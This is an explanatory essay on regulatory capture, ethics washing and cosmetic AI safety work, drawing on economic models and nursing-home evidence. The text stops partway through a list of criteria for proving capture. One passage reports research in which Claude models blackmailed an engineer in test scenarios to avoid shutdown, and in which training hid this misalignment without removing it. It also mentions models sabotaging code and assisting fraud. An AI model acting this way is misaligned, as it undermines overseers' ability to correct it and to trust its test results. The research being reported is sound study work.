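# Regulatory capture, ethics washing and the co-option of AI safety resources

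## Safety resources and the interests around them

Companies that build advanced AI also pay for much of the work meant to make it safe, and they advise the governments that write rules for it. Critics argue that this steers safety work toward things that look protective but change little. They name three ways this could happen. Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on those who make or enforce the rules leads to policy outcomes against the public interest. Ethics washing means signalling a commitment to ethics without doing enough to match it. Co-option means absorbing potential critics, or their resources, into an organisation so that they no longer threaten its course. Defenders of the companies reply that a firm selling AI has strong reasons to want it safe, and that people often allege capture to gain an advantage.

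### Frontier companies and safety work

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. *Leading AI companies*, by the research group Epoch AI, credits a handful of companies and laboratories with the world's most powerful systems. The five largest developers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

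Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its designers intend. It is a large part of safety work but not all of it, since a perfectly obedient model could still help someone build a weapon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that preventing misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. He writes that keeping a model under human control depends on careful training, how well developers can look inside the model, and their willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong.

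One safety researcher might spend a week trying to get a model to explain how to culture a pathogen, while another gives it a simulated office job with an easy way to cheat and watches what it does. Others trace the computations behind an answer, or build software that monitors the model as it works and can stop it. Withholding a model requires a decision rather than research, but it can cost more than all of this other work.

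### What is scarce

Safety resources are the researchers, money, computing power, access to models and political attention devoted to making AI safe.

Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research and 500 did policy and other non-technical work. Training fellowships expect to train another 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the field probably doesn't lack willing beginners.

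The best single list of the field's charitable funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest. It puts the 2025 giving of the largest, Coefficient Giving, at $409 million. The 2025 figures for all the funders in its main table add up to about $566 million, with some double counting and some guesswork. Giving is growing fast. On a narrower count that covers technical safety, security and bringing new people into the field, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. These sums are still small next to what the AI companies spend. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which the 2025 total from Manifund's table would cover about five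 days.

Computing power, or compute, is harder to count because companies rarely publish how they divide it. Anthropic has published one figure, which covers a single week. Safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is a share of research compute only, and it isn't comparable to the 20% in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, which is the extra compute used to monitor models.

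Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides a growing stock of compute among customers, safety research and capability research (work that makes models more powerful). Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. If it comes from capability research, new capabilities arrive later and safety knowledge has more time to build up. If it comes from customers, capabilities arrive on the same dates but customers get worse service. In Gan's baseline, moving customers' compute to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% on a pessimistic assumption and from 25% to 14% on a milder one. These figures depend on assumed parameters and are not forecasts, but they explain why people argue over the split.

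There is no standard way to measure access or political attention. Outsiders need a company's permission to test its unreleased models, however much grant money they have. Legislators have limited time for AI, and both supporters and opponents of regulation spend money to influence how they use it. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political spending group that set out to discourage AI regulation, starting with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026, the group was reporting no new donations for the quarter, and groups that favour safety rules had become a major source of campaign money.

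### Who decides

The companies allocate compute and access, and they employ many of the researchers. Safety work can bring them customers, recruits, fewer accidents and a friendlier hearing from governments. It can also slow them down in a race they believe they must win. Anthropic's legal structure reflects both pressures. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake will generally elect a majority of the board. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the company expects to lose to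 its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research.

Governments control the law, some research money and the power to demand information. A safe industry gives them security and public trust. They risk blame if an accident happens, but also if strict rules send investment abroad. Some governments pool money with the industry. For example, the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million at the UK's AI Security Institute, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and charities.

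Philanthropic funders answer to no voters or customers, so they can back unpopular work but can also persist in mistakes for a long time. They gain influence over a young field, and a few of them have a great deal of it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the safety nonprofit's principal supporters, and all three also appear in Manifund's short table.

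Universities gain grants, equipment and publishable results from AI safety research. They risk becoming irrelevant because frontier models cost far more than a university can spend, so a gift of compute from industry is hard to refuse. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised $250 million worth of compute over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Outside evaluators, who test models or grade companies, depend on a reputation for rigour, but those who need a company's cooperation can lose that cooperation by publishing unfavourable findings.

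### Dispersed costs, hidden quality and divided loyalty

Three ideas from political economy explain why such a set of interests might produce poor results even when everyone in it is decent.

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson set out the best-known explanation of why a small group with a concentrated interest tends to beat a large group with a dispersed one. Suppose a town limits the number of taxis. Its 200 drivers each earn an extra $5,000 a year, or $1 million in total, while its 100,000 residents each pay an extra $15 a year in fares, or $1.5 million in total. The town as a whole loses, but the drivers go to the council meeting and the residents don't, because saving $15 isn't worth an evening. Even a resident who cares does better to let a neighbour go, since lower fares would benefit them both. Olson called this free riding and argued that it gets worse as a group grows. In AI, the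 small group is a few companies with billions at stake, and the large group is everyone an accident might harm, including people not yet born.

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows much more than the other. For example, a mechanic tells a driver that the brakes are new. The driver can't see them, and having a second mechanic look costs nearly as much as the repair, so most drivers pay without checking. An honest garage that charges for new parts then has trouble competing with one that only cleans the old ones.

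A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes a duty to one person stands to gain by failing in it. Suppose an estate agent who wants sales to go through recommends a surveyor to buyers. The surveyor works for the buyer but depends on the agent for future jobs, and a surveyor who keeps finding rot will get fewer referrals. This is a conflict of interest even if every report is honest. Some safety funders go to real expense to avoid such conflicts. When Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI companies, by default it donates its equity to a malaria charity so that its policy grants stay independent of any financial interest. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

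### The argument for drift

Put together, these ideas give the central claim of the critics. Call safety work cosmetic when it improves how safe a system or company appears by much more than it reduces risk, whatever the motive behind it. The argument then has four premises:

1. Companies gain from appearing safe.
2. Outsiders cannot cheaply tell effective safety work from cosmetic work.
3. Companies, or bodies that depend on them, control much of the allocation of safety resources.
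4. Cosmetic work is often cheaper than effective work, or more useful commercially.

Safety resources can drift toward cosmetic work without anyone planning it. Suppose a manager with money for one project must choose between a polished set of test scores, ready in time for the product launch, and a six-month study that might find a reason to cancel the launch. If either would reassure customers and officials equally, the scores are the easier choice, and many such choices together produce the drift. Economists have formal models in which effort moves toward whatever an outsider can measure, and the theory of regulatory capture applies related reasoning to officials.

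The premise that companies gain from appearing safe is the easiest to accept. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* considers safety central to Anthropic's brand. Heidy Khlaaf, a critic quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. The two disagree about how well the brand reflects the company's practices, but both think it is worth money.

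There is also good evidence that outsiders see little of what AI labs do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the world can't see what is going on inside them, and the company proposes to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest systems. Even the 6% figure for safety compute rests on Anthropic's own accounting. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify such numbers. The auditors would have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that no undisclosed chips are running.

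Companies may also relabel capability research so that it falls outside a definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still holds when companies do this. They would rather it include some harmless work than miss relabeled capability research.

Outsiders can assess some of an AI company's safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic's lead rested partly on its transparency and its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An outside grader can read such a policy, but finding out whether it lowers the risk takes much more work.

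AI companies have nearly complete control over compute and access to unreleased models. They have much less control over charitable money, because Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder and keeps its distance from them. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may change that balance. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026, second only to Coefficient's $1 billion. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a much smaller joint industry fund of a little over $10 million, backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies.

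The claim that cosmetic work is cheaper or more useful to a company than effective work is the hardest to establish in general, because it depends on the work. It is most plausible when the effective measure is to delay a model, since holding one back earns nothing and a company that does it alone may lose ground to the others. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. But some effective work pays for itself. For example, a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

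### The rival hypothesis

People who hold the opposing view agree that companies want to look safe, but argue that they can't do so for long without being safe, because customers, courts and staff all punish companies that are less safe than they appear.

Businesses are giving AI agents access to their files, money and computers, and they notice when an agent does damage. The Morningstar analyst lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers as ways a failure could hurt Anthropic's investors. Some of the legal risk is already real. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. OpenAI has also made sacrifices that are hard to explain as publicity alone. Constantin reports that it paused some frontier training and took on the extra monitoring,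 although it did get publicity for both.

Skilled staff are scarce and can leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Employees also act politically. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI workers sided with Anthropic's politics over their boss's. A company that let its safety work become merely for show would have to hide this from its own staff, who are best placed to notice.

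Coxon's case can support either side. He gave up a possible fortune over safety, which is the kind of pressure the rival hypothesis depends on. But he also called Anthropic by far the most responsible company in the field and said that even the safest company could not keep its promises when facing competition.

The two hypotheses differ most clearly on harms that are slow, rare or hard to trace. When a chatbot hurts a child or an agent deletes a customer's records, a victim can sue or cancel a contract. A model that has learned to hide its mistakes from its testers may draw no complaints for years. If the rival hypothesis holds for such failures too, we would expect companies to pay for expensive precautions against them even where no outsider would notice if they were missing. The drift argument predicts instead that companies will cut those precautions first when money or time runs short.

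## Why effort moves to safety work that outsiders can see

Safety work is cosmetic if it makes outsiders think a system has become much safer than the work has actually made it. Because this definition depends on the work's effects, honest researchers can produce cosmetic work without knowing it. Suppose a company announces a filter for dangerous answers, and its customers come to believe that such answers are now half as common. The filter is cosmetic if it has reduced them by 2%, but not if it has reduced them by 45%, since the customers are then nearly right.

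A definition based on motive would be harder to use, because outsiders seldom know what a company intended and the people involved often intended different things. It would also leave out the time and money that well-meaning people waste. Motive matters when assigning blame, but it doesn't change how much risk remains.

### Failed, early and useful work

Research that fails isn't cosmetic if the team reports the failure. A team might spend a year on a method for detecting when a model lies, find that it doesn't work and publish that result, which doesn't make the company look safer. The project becomes cosmetic if the company still lists the detector among its safeguards.

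Early-stage research doesn't reduce risk yet, so it is fair to judge it by what it might achieve later. A study of a tiny model may be worth funding even if it has only a one-in-fifty chance of leading to something that works on a large one. Such research is cosmetic only if someone presents it as existing protection.

Plenty of visible work is also useful. A company that invites outsiders to break its safeguards, and then repairs what they break, gets both good publicity and a safer product. Whether such work is cosmetic can depend on what the company says about it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed industry cases and research on red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures. It concluded that companies may well use red-teaming effectively in private, but that offering it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater".

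### A sincere team with a useless test

Suppose five researchers at an AI company build a careful test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack, run it on every new model and publish the scores. Customers and officials assume that a bad score would stop a launch, but nothing the company does depends on the scores. This work is cosmetic by the definition above, even though nobody lied.

A test reduces risk indirectly, through the decisions it can change, so it is valuable even in years when every model passes, as long as a failure would have delayed the launch. It can also help other researchers find a fix. A test is useless if its result would have changed nothing, but outsiders can't tell that from the test itself.

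Researchers at Anthropic found a similar problem in their own training methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes their efforts to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on thousands of scenarios similar to the test. Examples of good behaviour cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but examples in which the model also gave good reasons cut it to about 3%. However, this kind of training did not reduce misalignment on separate audits. The researchers considered it risky because it made misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

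Anthropic had used such scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Training a model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 as much text, and that model also did better on a broader audit.

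If the team had stopped at the first method and published the 3% figure in good faith, the result would have been cosmetic. The team avoided this by using audits that didn't resemble the training. Even a method that passes such audits may leave other dangers in place. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

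In a paper on workplace safety, *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish what an organisation does to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to demonstrate, so organisations offer evidence of their safety activities instead. Rae and Provan don't conclude that organisations should stop these activities, because an organisation that couldn't convince others it was doing enough for safety would be unable to carry on its main business.

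The same thing happens to people whose whole job is safety. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrate on administrative, social and demonstrative work, and often cannot state an objective for their tasks. They find physical safety work harder to do in their organisations, where line managers' objectives take priority over their advice.

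### Paying for what can be measured

The standard economic explanation for such shifts comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In its model, a principal pays an agent who divides limited attention among several tasks. The principal can measure some tasks, perhaps inaccurately, and cannot measure others at all.

Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Suppose a school can test basic skills but not curiosity, and teaching either is equally tiring. A bonus for test scores rewards only the time a teacher spends on basic skills, so she stops encouraging curiosity, and a larger bonus won't change that. She will divide her time as the school wishes only if an hour spent on either pays the same. Since the school can't pay for curiosity, the bonus has to be zero. A fixed salary can therefore be the best contract even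 when the test measures basic skills perfectly.

This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's explicit assumption that teachers do some work without a bonus because they like it or think it matters. If teachers worked only for bonuses, none would teach curiosity under any contract.

When the two tasks compete less directly, some bonus may be worthwhile. The numerator of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for it is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂), where B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of the measured and unmeasured tasks. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the agent's cost function, is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. The bonus should reflect the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. If measured work makes the other task easier, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be larger. This could happen in AI if the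 tools a team built for a public test also helped it with unpublished work.

In AI, the agent is a company and the principal is everyone outside it whose opinion affects it. The bonus is sales, investment and friendlier officials. The measures outsiders use can be crude. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail. A school can drop its bonus, but customers and investors never agreed on a contract with the company and cannot easily stop rewarding a good score.

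An AI company can do more about the incentives of its own staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. The company could follow this advice by giving a separate team a fixed budget for safety work that outsiders won't see.

### A worked example

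An invented example shows how the shift works. A safety team has 100 units of effort to divide between visible work, v, and hidden work, h, and it reduces risk by 2√v + 4√h. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on either kind of work helps less than the one before. Hidden work is twice as productive as visible work for the same effort, because its coefficient is 4 rather than 2.

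Outsiders see all the benefit of visible work but only a share q of the benefit of hidden work. A company that cares only about how safe it looks maximises 2√v + 4q√h. It shifts effort between the two kinds of work until an extra unit would make it look equally safer in either, which happens when h = 4q²v.

| Share of hidden benefit detected (q) | Total effort | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Risk reduction |
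|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 44.7 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 35.8 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 28.3 |

When outsiders detect none of the hidden benefit of safety work, doubling the budget raises risk reduction from 20 to only 28.3, because all the new effort goes into visible work. Detecting just over a tenth of the hidden benefit would achieve as much with no extra effort, and detecting all of it would achieve far more. Better detection can therefore reduce risk more than a bigger budget, and independent audits are one possible way to improve detection.

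In this example, perfect detection is worth more than a doubled budget only when outsiders start out detecting less than about a sixth of the hidden benefit. If they already detect a quarter, doubling the budget gives 50.6 and perfect detection gives 44.7. The advantage of perfect detection also depends on hidden work being more productive than visible work. If the two were equally productive, perfect detection and a doubled budget would each raise the result from 20 to 28.3. The example also assumes that detection uses no resources, but real inspectors need pay and take up researchers' time.

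The visible work in the table reduces risk by as much as outsiders believe, so none of it is cosmetic. The loss comes entirely from neglecting better work. Suppose instead that the visible work is cosmetic, and reduces risk by only 0.2√v while outsiders still credit it with 2√v. The company's choices stay the same because it maximises credit. When q is zero, it appears to reduce risk by 20 but actually reduces it by 2.

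### Evidence from nursing homes

American nursing homes provide some of the best field evidence for the multitask model. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after the government began publishing scores for some aspects of their care, those scores improved while quality on the unpublished measures got worse. There was no sign that homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, so they seem to have shifted effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones. Customers had also started to respond to the published scores, so homes had something to gain by improving them.

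Some of the reported improvement may not have been real, which would be another example of effort going into appearances. Nursing homes supply much of the data themselves, and *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites earlier research that found they substantially underreport at least some of the indicators.

Inspections raise the chance of detection, but perhaps only while they last. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* finds that nursing homes respond strongly to a central quality inspection and that nearly all of these responses disappear as soon as it ends. The ratings still predict which homes are better than others. Grades for AI companies could likewise rank the companies correctly while making all of them look safer than they usually are.

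### When a safety law lowers safety

Effort can also move between companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both, with strict penalties. The game then runs as follows:

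1. The regulator announces the minimum levels.
2. The generalist invests in the model's safety and performance, or stays out.
3. The specialist adds more safety or performance, or stays out.
4. The finished product earns revenue, which rises with both safety and performance, and the two firms split it in fixed proportions.

If either firm stays out, neither earns anything.

In their simplest example, each unit of safety adds 1 to revenue, the two firms split revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The same rules apply separately to performance. With no regulation, each firm adds 0.25 of safety, because beyond that point more safety would cost the firm more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875 from safety.

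If the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, less than the 0.5 it already reaches, the specialist must meet that minimum whatever it starts with. The generalist can therefore add no safety, avoid the whole cost and still collect half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it gets without the law. The specialist then supplies only the required 0.4, so the law has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.4. A minimum of 0.3 would have changed nothing, because the generalist would collect only 0.15 by adding no safety.

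Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. For games with quadratic costs like these, they prove that some minimum will backfire whenever both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. A minimum backfires only if it is at or below the level the market would have reached without regulation, and never if the law applies to the generalist alone. In simulations, backfiring still occurred when the firms could bargain over their shares of the revenue.

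Stronger rules on both firms can have the opposite effect. Suppose the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. Each firm adds 0.5 and makes 0.5 × 1 − 0.5² = 0.25 from safety. Safety doubles and both firms earn more. Without the law, each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both do less than would be best for them jointly. They could promise each other to do more, but the generalist knows that the specialist, which moves last, would gain by cutting back. A legal minimum makes the promise believable, but if the minimum is too high, a firm will leave the market.

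### What drives the two results

A safety minimum for the finished product can backfire only if the generalist moves first and the specialist can supply whatever safety is missing. A specialist could plausibly fix a medical chatbot that gives bad advice about doses. A small software firm is much less likely to be able to fix a model that can explain how to make a pathogen or has learned to deceive its testers. If only the generalist can fix the problem, the minimum puts pressure on the generalist too.

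Whether regulation backfires also depends on how the specialist responds. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a similar supply chain, with one provider and several competing firms downstream, and finds no backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified quadratic costs and to their leaving out competition and bargaining over fees. In Laufer and colleagues' example, an unregulated specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, so the product is less safe if the generalist does less work. In Tsoy's model, the firms raise safety to a target set by their own costs and expected losses from accidents. A legal minimum below that target changes nothing, and one above it raises safety. Which model fits better depends on whether real firms add a standard set of safeguards or keep working until a product is safe enough for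 them.

The mutual gain requires revenue to rise with safety, so buyers must be able to recognise a safer product. If they can't, a strict law might still benefit the public, but it would reduce the firms' profits. The gain is also less certain when work on safety and work on performance strongly help or hinder each other.

Both models also assume that the regulator can measure safety correctly. If the regulator sees only part of it, a strict minimum may act like a large bonus for test scores. A company could then comply by moving people from safety work the regulator can't see to work it can, so a stronger rule might leave the public less safe.

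### Reputation, liability and conscience

These models would be misleading about AI companies if the companies had enough reason of their own to care about hidden safety. In the worked example, suppose outsiders detect none of the benefit of hidden work, but the company expects to bear a quarter of the losses that this work would prevent. The company will choose 80 units of visible work and 20 of hidden work, the same split as if outsiders could detect a quarter of the benefit.

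Reputation can create such an interest even for a company that never takes the blame. In Tsoy's model, customers blame the downstream firm when a chatbot goes wrong, so that firm will pay more for a safer AI model and the provider gains from making one. The provider may still invest too little, because it doesn't capture all the benefit. Competition generally pushes downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, though it can also leave them with less money to invest. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors that become rarer with more safety data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The analysis is therefore good evidence that markets can reward companies for reducing toxic or careless answers, but it isn't evidence that they will reward companies for preventing a rare disaster.

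Liability can penalize companies for failures that don't damage their reputations. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that strict liability, warranties and insurance premiums raise what companies are willing to spend on checking AI systems, because they make companies pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. This works only if someone traces the harm to the company and the company or its insurer can pay. A company cannot fully pay for a disaster whose damages exceed its assets.

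The most direct challenge to the models is that some staff care about hidden work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's own case for fixed pay relies on such people. But caring about a mission doesn't always stop effort from moving to visible work. In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit nursing homes responded to published scores as strongly as for-profit ones, with quality rising where the public could see it and falling where it was less visible. The nonprofits had fewer citations for deficiencies, so their mission may have raised the general standard of care without preventing the decline in its less visible parts.

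Competition for staff could weaken this protection further. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole use a formal model to show that employers competing for talent can drive up performance pay, which moves effort away from risk management, cooperation and long-term investment. AI companies compete intensely for researchers, but the result matters less where pay doesn't depend on measured output.

Kutasov and colleagues' work counts in the staff's favour. They checked whether a good score meant what it appeared to mean, though few outsiders would have noticed if they hadn't, and they published a result that reflected badly on a model their company had released. But publishing it also earned them credit, so we can infer little from this case about how much of this work AI companies do when nobody outside will hear of it.

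## What regulatory capture is and how it is proved

A government inspector can demand to see safety work that customers and investors never see, but this only helps if the inspector acts for the public. Under regulatory capture, industry influence turns policy against the public. Both the influence and the harm are hard to prove, and people often allege capture after showing only one or neither.

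### Regulation as a favour to industry

The modern theory began with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He rejected the common view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. A government can tax, forbid and compel, so an industry that can direct those powers can make money in ways the market doesn't offer. It might want cash, limits on new competitors, fixed prices, or measures that hurt rival products. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine.

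Rules can be worth more to an industry than cash. Stigler's example was the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Capture in which burdensome rules keep out competitors is called entry-barrier capture.

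Stigler also tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railroads most on short journeys, so if railroads had influenced the limits, states with shorter rail hauls should have had stricter ones, and they tended to. Limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. Together, these three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

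The Texas and Louisiana rules are hard to explain except as a favour to railroads. The comparison between states is weaker evidence, because a legislature that cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify it with the idea. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket praises the article but argues that its most famous line, about industries acquiring regulation, is overstated.

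### The price of an honest report

Stigler's theory did not explain how an industry gets its way when the legislature could overrule a bad regulator. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained this by what the agency knows and the legislature doesn't. A legislature doesn't know how cheaply a company could operate, so it sends an agency to find out. Sometimes the agency finds evidence that the company's costs are lower than it says. The agency can hide this evidence but cannot forge it. If the agency reports the evidence, the legislature pays the company less. If the agency stays silent, the company keeps the extra profit and can share some of it with the agency.

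Let G be what the company gains from silence, and let k be the fraction of each dollar it spends on the official that the official actually benefits from. This fraction is less than one because bribes are illegal, and a disguised favour, such as a job offer in two years' time, is usually worth less to the official than it costs the company. The most the company can transfer is therefore kG. If r is the official's reward for an honest report, a purely selfish official will report honestly only if

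r ≥ kG.

In words, the reward for honesty must be at least as large as the transfer with which the company could buy silence.

Suppose silence about a dangerous test result is worth $10 million to an AI company, and each dollar the company spends to buy that silence is worth 30 cents to the inspector (k = 0.3). The government would have to pay the inspector at least $3 million for reporting the result, which no government would do. A strict ban on later jobs in the industry might cut k to 0.02, which would lower the necessary reward to $200,000. The government could also reduce G, the company's gain from silence, by making less money depend on any one report. Laffont and Tirole found that this can be worthwhile even when it weakens the company's incentive to keep its costs down. The threat of capture can therefore make regulation worse even if nobody takes a bribe.

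Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed this literature and organised it with a similar three-level model. It also covered officials who move to industry jobs, lobbyists who supply information, and companies that use threats instead of favours. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* uses the review's definition of capture as a process in which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that supervise them. On its own, this wording could cover a company that talks an official out of a mistake, so later definitions also require harm to the public.

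Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam (2013), in *Corporations and Regulators*, put the official's risks into a similar condition. A favourable decision is worth B to the company and costs the official C, and the official's cooperation raises the probability of that decision by Δ. A transfer of t leaves both of them better off if

ΔB > t > ΔC.

If B is $1 billion, C is $2 million and Δ is 0.1, any transfer between $200,000 and $100 million would work. The official's cost, C, depends on the risk of detection, the money and reputation at stake, and personal integrity. Albino and colleagues expect capture to be widespread because companies can gain billions from a decision, while an individual rarely has more than millions to lose.

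That conclusion goes further than the model can support. The inequality shows when two selfish parties would both gain from a deal, and so have a motive to make one. It holds for almost every regulator of a large industry, yet regulators do impose expensive rules on powerful companies. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a collection of studies on capture, conclude that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme diagnoses and that capture varies greatly in degree and kind.

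### Officials who share the industry's outlook

An official may also favour an industry without any deal, because they have come to see the world as the industry does. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture and describes three ways it can work. Officials tend to trust people they regard as members of their own group. They defer to people of higher status, even on matters unrelated to the source of that status. They tend to adopt the views of people they meet socially.

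Laboratory experiments support the psychology behind cultural capture. In one that Kwak describes, experimenters labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz but actually more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. These experiments measure small favours between strangers, so they make cultural capture believable but don't show how much it changes policy.

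Kwak's main example is the regulation of American banks before the financial crisis that began in 2007. In 1992, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank for charging late fees that she said were illegal in her state. During the case, the agency that supervised national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant Citibank had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where it had placed its credit card business because the rules there suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won. In 2003, the same agency proposed to override more state laws and received over 2,700 letters. Most of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it.

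This looks like capture, but Kwak explains why it is hard to prove. Letting a bank ignore fifty sets of fee limits might make credit cheaper, so an honest official could have supported the rule. The later crisis doesn't prove capture either, because a sensible policy can have a bad result. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a blog post about his chapter, Kwak writes that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. An official would sign the same rule whether his belief in free markets came from dinners with bankers or from reading economics.

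### What counts as proof

The most demanding standard comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the introduction to the volume that contains Kwak's chapter. They would accept a claim of capture only if it establishes all of the following:

1. An account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
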